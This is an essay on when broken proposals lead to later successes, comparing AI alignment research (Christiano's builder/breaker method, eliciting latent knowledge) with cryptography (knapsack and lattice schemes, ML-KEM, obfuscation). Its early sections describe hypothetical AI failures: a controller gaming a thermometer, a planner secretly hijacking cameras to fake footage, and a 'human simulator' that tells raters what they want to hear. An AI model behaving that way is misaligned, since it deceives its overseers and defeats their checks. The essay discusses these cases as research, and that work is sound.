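# When broken alignment proposals lead somewhere and when they are dead ends

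## What it means for a proposal to break, and what can survive

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, though researchers define it in several incompatible ways. A common definition, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* repeats, covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. Because scientists still largely do not know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, much of the research pursues the narrower aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

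Most proposed alignment methods have turned out to have serious flaws. Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, had a similar start in the 1970s and 1980s, when inventors published schemes and other people broke them. Some of the broken schemes supplied parts of later ones that remained secure, while others took years of patching and contributed little to later work. Anyone choosing what to work on would like to tell these cases apart in advance.

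A proposal is a concrete scheme, protocol, algorithm or logic, together with a claim about what it guarantees. A break is an attack, counterexample or proof that shows the guarantee does not hold. A repair changes the broken proposal to restore the guarantee while keeping the main idea. A successor is a later proposal that depends on an identifiable part of the failed one; it is not enough that its inventors had read about the earlier scheme or found it inspiring. A dead end is a failed proposal with no known successor that has held up.

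Cryptographers can state unusually precise guarantees. They start from a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve a particular computational problem efficiently. The best-known example is factoring. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Cryptographers then look for a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break their scheme could also solve the hard problem.

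Michael Rabin's encryption scheme of 1979 has a short proof that decrypting without the secret key is as hard as factoring. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes m² mod n, the remainder on dividing m² by n, so decrypting means finding a square root modulo n. Suppose someone has a machine that finds such roots without the primes. They can pick a random number r, give the machine r² mod n, and get back a root s. There are normally four possible roots, and the input is the same whichever of them was r, so about half the time s is neither r nor −r. In those cases r − s is a multiple of exactly one of the two primes, and the ordinary algorithm for greatest common divisors, applied to r − s and n, finds that prime and so factors n. If factoring is hard, then no efficient machine of this kind exists.

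A scheme with a reduction can still fail in two ways. First, the assumption can be false. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes the whole area of quantum-resistant encryption as "littered with broken algorithms". Second, the proof can cover too few kinds of attack, as it does for Rabin's scheme. Rabin's reduction shows that a machine for taking square roots modulo n can be used to factor n. An attacker who can persuade the key's owner to decrypt a few chosen numbers can use the owner as that machine, and so factor n.

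Alignment researchers rarely have anything this precise. Much of their work concerns scalable oversight, methods that let people judge AI work too complex for them to check directly. If an AI system writes a plan that no human can follow, a human's rating of the plan is weak evidence of whether it is safe. One family of proposals has AI assistants split the judgement into pieces small enough for a person. Another has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Researchers often have to reason about hypothetical cases to find out whether such a scheme would work on systems more capable than any they can test.

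### The builder and the breaker

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He cared most about failures in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He also counted an algorithm as a failure if it cost so much more than the unsafe alternative that nobody would use it.

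*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes testing a proposal as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might go wrong. The builder says what the trained system should do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible or contradicts itself. The breaker needs a new scenario if that argument succeeds; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

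Suppose a pharmacy wants a program to run its vaccine refrigerator, which has to stay between 2 and 8 degrees. The builder proposes to score the program on the thermometer log, with a small penalty for using electricity. The breaker objects that the program could aim cold air at the thermometer and let the shelves warm up. The builder points out that the refrigerator has one fixed vent, so the program can't aim the air, and the objection fails. The breaker then notes that the thermometer takes a reading only every ten minutes, and that air cools faster than vials do. The program could chill the air just before each reading and save electricity the rest of the time, and the log would look perfect while the vaccines spoiled. The builder has no answer to this and has to propose something else, perhaps a probe inside a dummy vial. The original proposal is broken even though nobody has shown that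 a real program would cheat in this way, because a break only requires that it could.

Christiano's own rounds of proposing and breaking were more exotic. He began with an AI that predicts camera footage, has humans rate the predicted footage, and searches for plans that rate well. The search might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows pleasant but false footage, so he considered giving the raters AI assistants. That fails if some of the AI's knowledge comes from an enormous search over models of the world, with too many intermediate results to store and too much computation needed to reproduce them, because the assistants then have no way to divide up the work. His next candidate, imitative generalization, searches only among models of the world that a human could understand with help. He imagined it failing for an AI that simulates everything atom by atom, then realized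 that such an AI was impossible because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. But when he replaced the atoms with some simpler but alien level of description, the same difficulty came back.

The process can end well in two ways. It can produce an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, and Christiano guessed at a 25–50% chance of finding one. Or it can produce a general account of why every algorithm fails, which would at least show what extra assumptions a working approach needs.

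A commenter under *My research methodology* pointed out that formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, has a mechanical version of this loop. The goal is to find an x for which a property P(x, y) holds for every y. The loop starts with any x and an empty list, then looks for a y that makes P(x, y) false. If there is none, x is the answer. Otherwise it adds that y to the list, finds a new x that works for every y on the list, and repeats. In alignment, x is a proposal and y is a way the world might be. The loop discards every x except the last but keeps every counterexample.

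The analogy is loose, because a program checker can verify that P(x, y) is false, whereas Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise. *Eliciting latent knowledge* requires somewhat more of the breaker, who has to argue that the AI system understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and had the information to give the right one. Even so, "broken" in this literature often means "could fail in the worst case", which is a weaker finding than a working attack on a cipher. A commenter on the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objected that the method pushes researchers to give up simple approaches because of speculative dangers, when an experiment might show that the danger does not arise. The essay's author replied that the builder is free to make that argument. This is a fair description of the rules, but it means that some proposals people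 call broken may only be unproven.

### What can be left over

When a proposal does break, several kinds of thing can outlive it:

- A definition of the problem. Early cryptographers worked with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and Christiano notes that these only gradually became formal definitions of security.
- A list of requirements. After the refrigerator's failure, any new scheme has to tie the score to the temperature of the vials.
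- A technique. Christiano's second round kept the human ratings from the first and changed only the help that the raters get.
- A proof strategy. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map was wrong, but Percy Heawood used its central argument to prove the result for five colours, and the computer-assisted proof of 1976 followed Kempe's general plan.
- A named obstacle. Christiano and colleagues considered training an AI to answer questions about what is really happening, using cases that people can judge for themselves. A system that works out what a human would say scores as well on those cases as one that reports the truth. They called it the "human simulator".
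- The attack itself, which other people can try on other schemes.

Finding an obstacle is more useful when it rules out many proposals at once. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the human simulator as one member of a large class of systems that model the feedback process and aim for good feedback. Such a system is consistent with the feedback no matter what the feedback was meant to teach, so any scheme that trains on feedback has to deal with this problem.

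Attacks also provide evidence about the schemes that withstand them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI systems were becoming good at finding attacks at an almost ideal time, because the world is just now choosing replacements for its old public-key algorithms. In the best case, we will have good reason to trust the hard problems that survive.

Almost every broken proposal leaves behind at least the attack that broke it, so showing that something survived is easier than showing that it helped solve anything.

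### Productive mistakes, and mistakes that comfort

Adam Shimi (2022), writing for the alignment company Conjecture in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, would not have bet on any alignment proposal of the time but thought the field was making progress. His title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who remembered his friend Yutaka Taniyama as gifted at "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him and found good mistakes hard to make. Nielsen (2017), in *Is there a tension between creativity and accuracy?*, had already used the phrase for scientists whose early errors somehow led them to the truth.

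Shimi's evidence is historical. Copernicus's system at first predicted the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's. Complexity theorists have learned more from asking why their problems are hard than from waiting for clean solutions. Shimi recommends a habit of the investor Paul Graham, who responds to a lame-sounding startup by asking what great company it might become. He then goes through seven alignment research programmes, doubting each but crediting it with something, mostly clearer language or a sharper view of the problem. This is real progress, but still some distance from a working part of a solution.

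One commenter under *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* thought the post conflated two kinds of success. A failed idea may help solve the problem it was aimed at, or it may prove useful for something else. People look back on both as triumphs, but the commenter argued that for alignment, only help with the original problem counts: ideas "need to be useful for this."

Shimi's examples look different under that rule. Copernicus passes, since later astronomers did explain the motions of the planets. Computer science, which Shimi traces to the debate over the foundations of mathematics, is an important result, but not the kind that debate was seeking. Even Taniyama fits awkwardly, because his work led to a result he wasn't aiming for. He and Shimura arrived at a conjecture linking two kinds of mathematical object, and decades later Andrew Wiles proved enough of it to settle Fermat's Last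 Theorem. Graham's startups are the weakest comparison, because a company that fails at its first product and gets rich on its second has still succeeded.

Another commenter raised the possibility that the problem has no solution, which the essay leaves out. Mathematicians looked for a general formula for equations of the fifth degree, built from arithmetic and roots, until they proved that none exists. A similar proof about alignment would pass the strict test, because people would learn from it to stop trying and do something else. The commenter said Shimi was open to such arguments. Christiano's second way of ending well is close to this.

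Wei Dai, a computer engineer who knows cryptography well, became much more pessimistic about alignment because of the comparison with cryptography, and in the comments on *My research methodology* he asked why Christiano had not. He had given his reasons in an earlier reply to Christiano. He agreed that some ideas look hopeless but work out after a great deal of effort, and gave public-key cryptography as an example. But he wrote that all of the earliest public-key algorithms people deployed were broken, even though later ones were based on them. For example, an attacker who can request decryptions of other messages can break the original 1977 form of RSA. Modern versions keep its arithmetic and add random padding.

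Wei Dai worried about how long this kind of refinement takes. Cryptographers needed decades to turn the word "secure" into precise conditions, such as that an attacker who can get any other ciphertext decrypted still cannot tell which of two texts a given ciphertext hides. They needed that long even though definitions come fairly easily in cryptography and anybody can run an algorithm to test it. He expected defining and testing to be many times harder in alignment. If researchers only have time to reach ideas "in the right neighborhood", he thought, those ideas could be worse than nothing, because people would feel safer building and deploying powerful systems.

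Christiano was not persuaded. In his experience, theorists can usually describe a hypothetical attack on a practical system well before anyone carries it out, and the problem is that nobody prioritizes fixing it. He also doubted the analogy because he saw alignment as more about avoiding creating an adversary than about keeping one out. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

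Shimi and Wei Dai agree that broken ideas feed later ones. They disagree about whether there is time for this and how much harm a nearly right idea can do in the meantime. Both questions depend on how early anyone can recognise a mistake worth building on. One commenter asked about this, prompting the reply that wanted ideas to be useful "for this." The commenter granted that many great ideas looked like garbage at first, but added that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too," and asked whether the ideas that later proved valuable had recognisable qualities at the time, or came from similar processes or environments. We can't answer this from Shimi's examples, because he chose ideas that had already worked out.

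## Knapsack encryption and the lattice cryptography that followed

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes, known as the knapsack. It was very fast and seemed to rest on a famously hard problem, but Adi Shamir broke it four years later. Most web browsers now support ML-KEM, an encryption standard whose mathematics looks a lot like the knapsack's. This makes the knapsack a good first case for testing whether a failed idea led to a later success or merely came before it.

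### An easy sum in disguise

The scheme uses the subset-sum problem, also known as the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every list.

Some lists are easy, though. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, 57, 120, 251, each number is larger than the sum of the earlier ones. Cryptographers call such a list superincreasing. Suppose the total is 193. We can't use 251 because it is too large. We must use 120, because the smaller numbers only add up to 113. That leaves 73, so we must use 57 for the same reason. That leaves 16, which is 14 plus 2.

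Merkle and Hellman proposed keeping a list like this private and publishing a disguised version. Stamp's *Lattice Reduction Attack on the Knapsack* works through an example with these numbers. The private numbers add up to 484, so the owner picks a larger modulus, 491, and a multiplier, 41. She multiplies each private number by 41, divides by 491 and publishes the remainder.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
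| Private list | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 30 | 57 | 120 | 251 |
| Public list | 82 | 123 | 287 | 83 | 248 | 373 | 10 | 471 |
| Message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To send the byte 10010110, the sender adds the public numbers that stand above a 1, which gives 82 + 83 + 373 + 10 = 548. An eavesdropper who sees 548 has to solve a subset-sum problem on a list with no obvious pattern. The owner of the key knows that multiplying by 12 undoes multiplying by 41, because 12 × 41 = 492, which is one more than the modulus. She computes 548 × 12 = 6,576, takes the remainder modulo 491 and gets 193. This is the sum of the private numbers in the same positions, and the method just described identifies them as 2, 14, 57 and 120. Their positions give back the byte. A realistic key would have about a hundred numbers of roughly sixty digits each.

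The argument for security was that the subset-sum problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all of its cases would also solve thousands of other problems that no one has been able to solve efficiently. But Peikert and Crockett (2013), in *Cryptanalysis of Knapsack Cryptography*, point out that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It gives us reason to think that some lists are hard, but not that the lists produced by a particular key generator are. Merkle and Hellman's lists all had to turn back into an easy list after one multiplication, which very few lists do. They also lacked a reduction like Rabin's, which would have shown that breaking the scheme means solving the general problem.

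### Shamir's attack

*Scientific American* reported in August 1982 that Shamir had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem. The mathematician Hendrik Lenstra, whose algorithm Shamir had used, wrote *Integer Programming and Cryptography* to correct this. The article explains that Shamir had solved only the special knapsacks that occur in cryptography, and that the general problem was as hard as ever.

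The attack is a search for the owner's secret numbers, 12 and 491, or for others that work equally well. When the owner multiplies the public number 82 by 12, she gets 984, which is two 491s with 2 left over. So the fraction 2/82 is slightly less than 12/491, and the gap is small because the private number 2 is small. The same goes for 3/123 and 7/287. In general, if W is the secret multiplier for decryption, M the modulus, a a public number, s the matching private number and k the number of times that M goes into Wa, then

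W/M − k/a = s/(Ma).

The first few private numbers in a superincreasing list are tiny compared with M, so the first few fractions k/a are all very close to W/M and therefore to each other. The attacker knows the public numbers a but not the ks, so he looks for whole numbers k that make these fractions nearly equal. For a random list there usually aren't any, so any he finds are probably the right ones and give him a good estimate of W/M.

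Integer programming is the problem of finding whole numbers that satisfy several inequalities. It is also NP-complete, but Lenstra had just found a method that is efficient when the number of unknowns is fixed, and Shamir needed only four. With two unknowns, the problem is to decide whether a triangle on squared paper contains a grid point. This is easy if the triangle is fat, but a long thin triangle may contain no grid point and still have too many nearby to check. Lenstra stretches the plane until the triangle is equilateral, which skews the grid, and then describes the skewed grid using two short, nearly perpendicular vectors. Either the triangle is now so big that it must contain a grid point, or at most three rows of the grid cross it, and those rows can be checked.

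The attacker doesn't have to recover W and M exactly, because any fraction close enough to W/M will do. In Stamp's example, the pair 13 and 532 works as well as the owner's 12 and 491. Multiplying by 13 modulo 532 turns the public list into 2, 3, 7, 15, 32, 61, 130, 271, which is again superincreasing, and turns 548 into 208. Since 208 = 130 + 61 + 15 + 2, the attacker recovers the same byte.

Shamir's analysis covered only keys whose ciphertexts are less than twice as long as the messages, and it relied on an unproved assumption. Lagarias removed both the restriction and the assumption in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*. He showed that, for a fixed ratio of ciphertext to message length, the share of keys that survive the attack is at most a constant divided by the number of items in the list, so longer lists gave the key's owner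 almost no protection.

### More layers of the same disguise

Merkle and Hellman had already suggested a stronger version, the iterated knapsack, in which the owner disguises the list several times, using a new modulus and multiplier each time. Merkle was confident enough to offer $100 for breaking the basic scheme and $1,000 for breaking the iterated one.

Lagarias showed in *Knapsack Public Key Cryptosystems and Diophantine Approximation* that the extra layers don't remove the weakness. However many times the owner repeats the disguise, the ratios between public numbers almost always have "unusually good" approximations, his term for fractions with one shared denominator that fit much better than they would for a random list. Using these approximations to find a working key was harder than in Shamir's case, and Lagarias managed it only for two layers. Ernest Brickell broke the iterated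 scheme in 1984 and collected the $1,000. His attack could break forty layers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

Others varied the private list. Ronald Graham and Shamir, for example, gave each private number its own marker digit, surrounded by random digits, before disguising the list. Leonard Adleman broke that version. All these patches kept an easy list, because the owner could not decrypt without one, and hid it by multiplying modulo a secret number, which preserves sums. Attackers kept finding traces of the easy list in the public one.

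Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest's 1984 scheme is a partial exception. They took their easy problem from the algebra of finite fields and did not use the modular multiplication. The scheme lasted until 1998, when Serge Vaudenay broke it for the key sizes they had suggested. According to Stamp, some later knapsack schemes appear to be secure, but people avoid them because they associate the word "knapsack" with "broken".

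### Lattices and the LLL algorithm

The skewed grid in Lenstra's method is an example of a lattice. A lattice is the set of all points that can be reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some chosen vectors, called a basis. The same lattice has many bases. The vectors (−2, 5) and (−3, 6) generate the same points as (−1, 1) and (1, 2), but the second pair is much more useful for finding how short a vector in the lattice can be. Getting from the first pair to the second is easy here. Subtracting (−2, 5) from (−3, 6) gives (−1, 1), and subtracting three times that from (−2, 5) gives (1, 2).

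In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest vector. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, finds fairly short vectors. It repeatedly subtracts multiples of earlier basis vectors from later ones and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, until the basis vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. In n dimensions it guarantees a vector at most about 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest, and in practice it often finds a far shorter one than that.

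Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko, used LLL to attack knapsacks without looking for the private list. To decrypt 548, the attacker writes down nine vectors with nine entries each. The vector for the public number 82 has a 1 in first place and 82 in last place, the vector for 123 has a 1 in second place and 123 in last place, and so on. The ninth vector has −548 in last place. All other entries in the nine vectors are 0. Adding the ninth vector to those for 82, 83, 373 and 10 gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), which is the message followed by a zero. This vector is much shorter than most in the lattice, so LLL, which looks for short vectors, has a good chance of finding it. When Stamp ran LLL on this example, it was one of the nine vectors returned.

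How well this works depends on the density of the list, which is roughly how many numbers it contains divided by the length of the largest number in bits. At low density, the numbers are long compared with how many there are. Few wrong combinations then come close to the right total, which makes the true answer easier to identify. Peikert and Crockett give a proof that LLL solves almost all lists of n numbers with density below about 2/n. A method that always found the shortest vector would raise the limit to about 1/1.6.

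The layers added to the iterated knapsack to block Shamir's attack made it particularly vulnerable to the low-density attack. Each layer needs a modulus larger than the sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, so each layer makes the public numbers longer and lowers the density.

Lenstra remarked that cryptographers were arguably using the basis reduction inside his integer programming method more than the method itself. That basis reduction algorithm, LLL, was developed to factor polynomials. After the knapsack attacks it became a standard way to test public-key schemes, and Don Coppersmith later used it against RSA when messages were too predictable. Today, cryptographers choose key sizes for lattice-based encryption by estimating what the best descendants of LLL could break.

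### Sums with a proof behind them

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai published a function that looks like a knapsack. Its key is a list of random vectors whose entries are numbers modulo q. The input is a choice of which vectors to add, and the output is their sum modulo q. With q = 7 and the list (3, 5), (6, 1), (2, 4), (5, 5), choosing the first, third and fourth vectors gives (10, 14), which is (3, 0) modulo 7.

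This list has no hidden structure, unlike Merkle and Hellman's. Ajtai also proved that anyone who can reverse the function on random lists can find fairly short vectors in every lattice of a certain dimension, including the hardest. The knapsack scheme had no such link between random cases and worst cases.

In rough outline, later versions of the proof start with any lattice for which we know only a basis of long vectors. These vectors span a tile that repeats across space, and we divide the tile into small cells, q along each edge. We then take a random short step from the origin and note which cell of the tile it lands in. If the steps are just long enough to spread evenly over the tile, the cell's coordinates are a random vector modulo q. Many such steps give us a random key for Ajtai's function.

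Suppose someone can find two different choices from this list with the same sum. (Anyone who can reverse the function can do this using the trick from Rabin's proof. They make a random choice and reverse its sum, which will probably give them a different choice.) When we subtract one choice from the other, the cell coordinates cancel. After a small correction for where in each cell the steps landed, the same combination of steps ends exactly on a lattice point. Because the steps were short, that point gives us a vector shorter than the ones we started with. We can put it into the basis and repeat.

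For encryption, the owner also needs a way to undo what the sender did. Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork found one in 1997, and Oded Regev found a more practical one in 2005, based on a problem he called learning with errors. The owner picks a secret vector and publishes random equations about it, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, anybody could solve them with school algebra. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo q = 101 and the secret is (5, 8). For the random vector (10, 3), the exact answer is 5 × 10 + 8 × 3 = 74, and the owner publishes 75. For (40, 6), the exact answer is 248, which is 46 modulo 101, and she publishes 47.

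To send one bit, the sender picks some of the equations at random and adds them up. The two above give the vector (50, 9) and the answer 122, which is 21 modulo 101. He then adds about half of q, here 50, to the answer if the bit is 1, and nothing if it is 0. The owner puts her secret into the summed equation and gets 322, which is 19 modulo 101. If she received 71, the difference is 52, which is close to 50 and means 1. If she received 21, the difference is 2, which is close to 0 and means 0. Regev proved that anyone who can find the secret from such equations could use a quantum computer to solve hard lattice problems in their worst case.

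ML-KEM is a more compact relative of Regev's scheme. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2024 to protect against attacks by future quantum computers. Regev's scheme needs large tables of random numbers. ML-KEM builds its tables from blocks in which one row of 256 numbers determines all the others, by shifting the numbers along and changing some signs. Its middle-sized public key is therefore 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without this structure, needs 15,632 for comparable security. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH among the software that supports ML-KEM.

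### How much of this came from the knapsack

Knapsack encryption's clearest contribution to lattice cryptography was the attack on it, lattice reduction. Cryptographers learned how strong lattice reduction was largely by using it on knapsacks, and they still rely on that kind of analysis to choose ML-KEM key sizes. But the LLL reduction algorithm came from work on polynomials and would have existed without Merkle and Hellman.

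The idea of adding up a secret selection from a public list also reappears in Ajtai's function and Regev's encryption. Both depend on it, though in Regev's scheme the selection is random and no longer encodes the message. Regev's sender chooses which equations to include, whereas the sender in ML-KEM multiplies by small random coefficients. But Merkle and Hellman didn't invent subset sum, which is an old problem, and Ajtai's main contribution was a theorem about lattices that doesn't draw on their scheme.

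Nothing remains of Merkle and Hellman's own contribution, which was to disguise an easy subset-sum problem with modular arithmetic. In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Adriana Palacio and Gil Segev built public-key encryption that is provably as hard to break as random subset-sum problems, which is close to the security that knapsack encryption was meant to provide. But their scheme resembles Regev's much more than Merkle and Hellman's.

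So I would count the disguised list as a dead end, but later schemes put subset sum to better use. Most of modern lattice cryptography developed separately and arrived at the same mathematics as the knapsack. The proofs did not cover every lattice scheme, and some early signature schemes without one leaked their keys.

### The attack of November 2026

The knapsack failed because its lists were a special case. ML-KEM's lattices are a special case too, but their structure is public and saves space, whereas Merkle and Hellman's structure was the secret itself. And as Ryan notes, the most practical attacks on lattice schemes ignore the structure.

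Some people had worried about the lattices' structure anyway. Structured schemes have worst-case proofs of their own, but the cr.yp.to blog (2026) objected that the proof for ring-LWE, a close relative of ML-KEM's problem, assumes that problems on structured lattices are hard, and argued that no expert would now recommend relying on that assumption. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why people didn't simply accept larger keys, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him.

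In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by unreleased versions of its AI model Claude. One gives a quantum algorithm that exploits the kind of structure ML-KEM uses. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n). Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises such a running time from 2^64 to 2^81. Cryptographers had expected something closer to 2^n, which would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

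Before the papers came out, Aaronson concluded that problems of this kind could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes his later qualification that the running time also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, which is the number of blocks. This matters a great deal for ML-KEM, because its stronger versions keep n at 256 and add blocks.

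Anthropic had sent drafts to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations, but still far too many to carry out. The panel expects somebody to improve the new attack soon, but doesn't know whether this will make real keys any easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential.

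I think this breaks the general form of a hardness assumption but does not break ML-KEM itself. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the long-run security of ML-KEM and the related signature standard ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that it still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to move to them faster, starting with the systems most at risk. CIRG also recommended continuing the move, because a much smaller quantum computer than this attack requires could break the older public-key systems. It advised people to choose the highest security level that is practical for them and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics.

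If ML-KEM has to be replaced, one option is HQC, which uses different mathematics and which NIST has already chosen as a backup. Another is to return to lattices without the extra structure, as in Regev's original scheme, and accept longer keys. Anthropic found no better attack on these unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and its other three papers strengthen the case that they are secure.

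## Program obfuscation, from broken candidates to a construction on established assumptions

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that people can run it but can't find out how it works. In 1976, before anyone had published a public-key encryption scheme, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested using obfuscation to make one. The owner of a secret key would write a program that encrypts with it, obfuscate the program and publish the result. Anyone could then encrypt messages that only the owner could decrypt.

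Nobody knew how to scramble a program thoroughly enough to hide how it works. Companies tried, for example to protect DVDs from copying, but hackers kept undoing their work. In 2001 cryptographers proved that the most natural version of the goal is impossible. They published a candidate construction for a weaker version in 2013 and spent several years breaking it and similar ones. In 2020 they achieved the weaker version using assumptions that people had studied for other reasons.

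### Why a perfect black box is impossible

*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) gives an example of what obfuscation could do. In it, Barak is going on holiday and wants a colleague to read his encrypted email, but only messages about one urgent project. He could give her a program that contains his secret key, decrypts each message and displays it only if it mentions the project. But if she can understand the program, she can copy the key and read everything.

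A virtual black box obfuscator would solve this, because its output would reveal nothing the colleague couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of her choice. More exactly, for every efficient attacker who reads the scrambled code and answers a yes-or-no question about the program, there must be an efficient simulator that sees only inputs and outputs and answers yes with almost the same probability.

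*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof uses two secret random strings, α and β, each, say, 128 bits long. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

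Someone who can only submit inputs to C and D will see nothing but zeros unless they guess a 128-bit string, so they can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. But anyone who has the code can give C to D as input, and D will output 1 for the real C and almost certainly 0 for the program that always outputs zeros. This works however much the obfuscator scrambles the code, because the scrambled programs must still compute the same things. Joining C and D with a switch gives a single program that reveals its secret when someone runs one half on the other.

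The proof needs an extra step for circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates. A circuit only accepts inputs of a fixed length, and the scrambled C might be too long for D. So D outputs an encrypted copy of α and performs single logic operations on encrypted bits. The attacker uses these operations to run C on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and D outputs α if the final result decrypts to β.

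Barak and colleagues admitted that the example was somewhat contrived, but they also built a stronger version, in which anyone with working code can recover the whole original program. They also constructed encryption schemes that are secure in normal use, but whose key can be extracted by anyone who has a program that encrypts with it. Diffie and Hellman's plan therefore can't work for every encryption scheme.

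### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal. An indistinguishability obfuscator only has to make equivalent programs look alike. If two circuits C₁ and C₂ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then no efficient test A can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In symbols,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]|

must be negligible, where O is the obfuscator. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1, with some padding to make them equally long. Nobody who sees an obfuscated version should be able to tell which formula the programmer used.

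The impossibility proof doesn't apply here, because C and the program that always outputs zeros are not equivalent. Barak and colleagues saw "very slight" hope in the existence of an obfuscator that is too slow to use. It goes through all circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function.

It is less clear what this definition protects. It doesn't guarantee that Barak's key stays hidden unless some equivalent program hides it too, and if we had that program, we could just use it instead. But the 2001 paper also argues that no other method can do much better. Suppose somebody invents an excellent scrambler E for a program P. Since E(P) and P are equivalent, we can pad P to the length of E(P) and obfuscate both, and nobody will be able to tell the results apart. Anyone who has E(P) can obfuscate it, so the obfuscated E(P)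 reveals nothing that E(P) didn't. The obfuscated P therefore reveals nothing more than E(P) either.

### The 2013 candidate

Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) published the first general construction in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits*. It starts by turning a program into a series of shuffles. For example, a program that outputs 1 only if x and y are both 1 can be turned into four shuffles of the letters ABC. The first swaps the first two letters if x is 1, and the second swaps the last two if y is 1. The third and fourth repeat these steps. When x and y are both 1, the letters go to BAC, BCA, CBA and then CAB. When only one of them is 1, the same swap happens twice and undoes itself. The letters therefore end up as ABC exactly when the output is 0. David Barrington had proved in the 1980s that shuffles of five letters are enough for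 any shallow circuit, meaning one whose depth grows only with the logarithm of its size.

We can write each shuffle as a matrix. The obfuscated program is a list of pairs of matrices, and the user picks one from each pair according to the input, multiplies the chosen matrices and checks whether the letters have moved. To hide the shuffles, the obfuscator inserts a random matrix and its inverse between neighbours, and these cancel in the product. It also adds random factors that match up only if the user gives x the same value both times. But anybody who could see the matrix entries could still do algebra on them, so the obfuscator encodes every entry with a multilinear map.

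A multilinear map lets people add and multiply hidden numbers and then check whether the result is zero, ideally without learning anything else. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, also allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. But Shai Halevi's slides *Multilinear Attacks* (2015) call it "too 'all or nothing'" because the result is meaningless without the key, and anyone with the key can also read the intermediate values.

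Cryptographers already had weaker maps. Multiplying gᵃ by gᵇ adds the hidden numbers a and b, and since 2000 they had used pairings on elliptic curves to multiply two hidden numbers. But the 2013 obfuscator had to multiply together one hidden number for every shuffle. Garg, Gentry and Halevi had just proposed a map, known as GGH13, that seemed able to do this.

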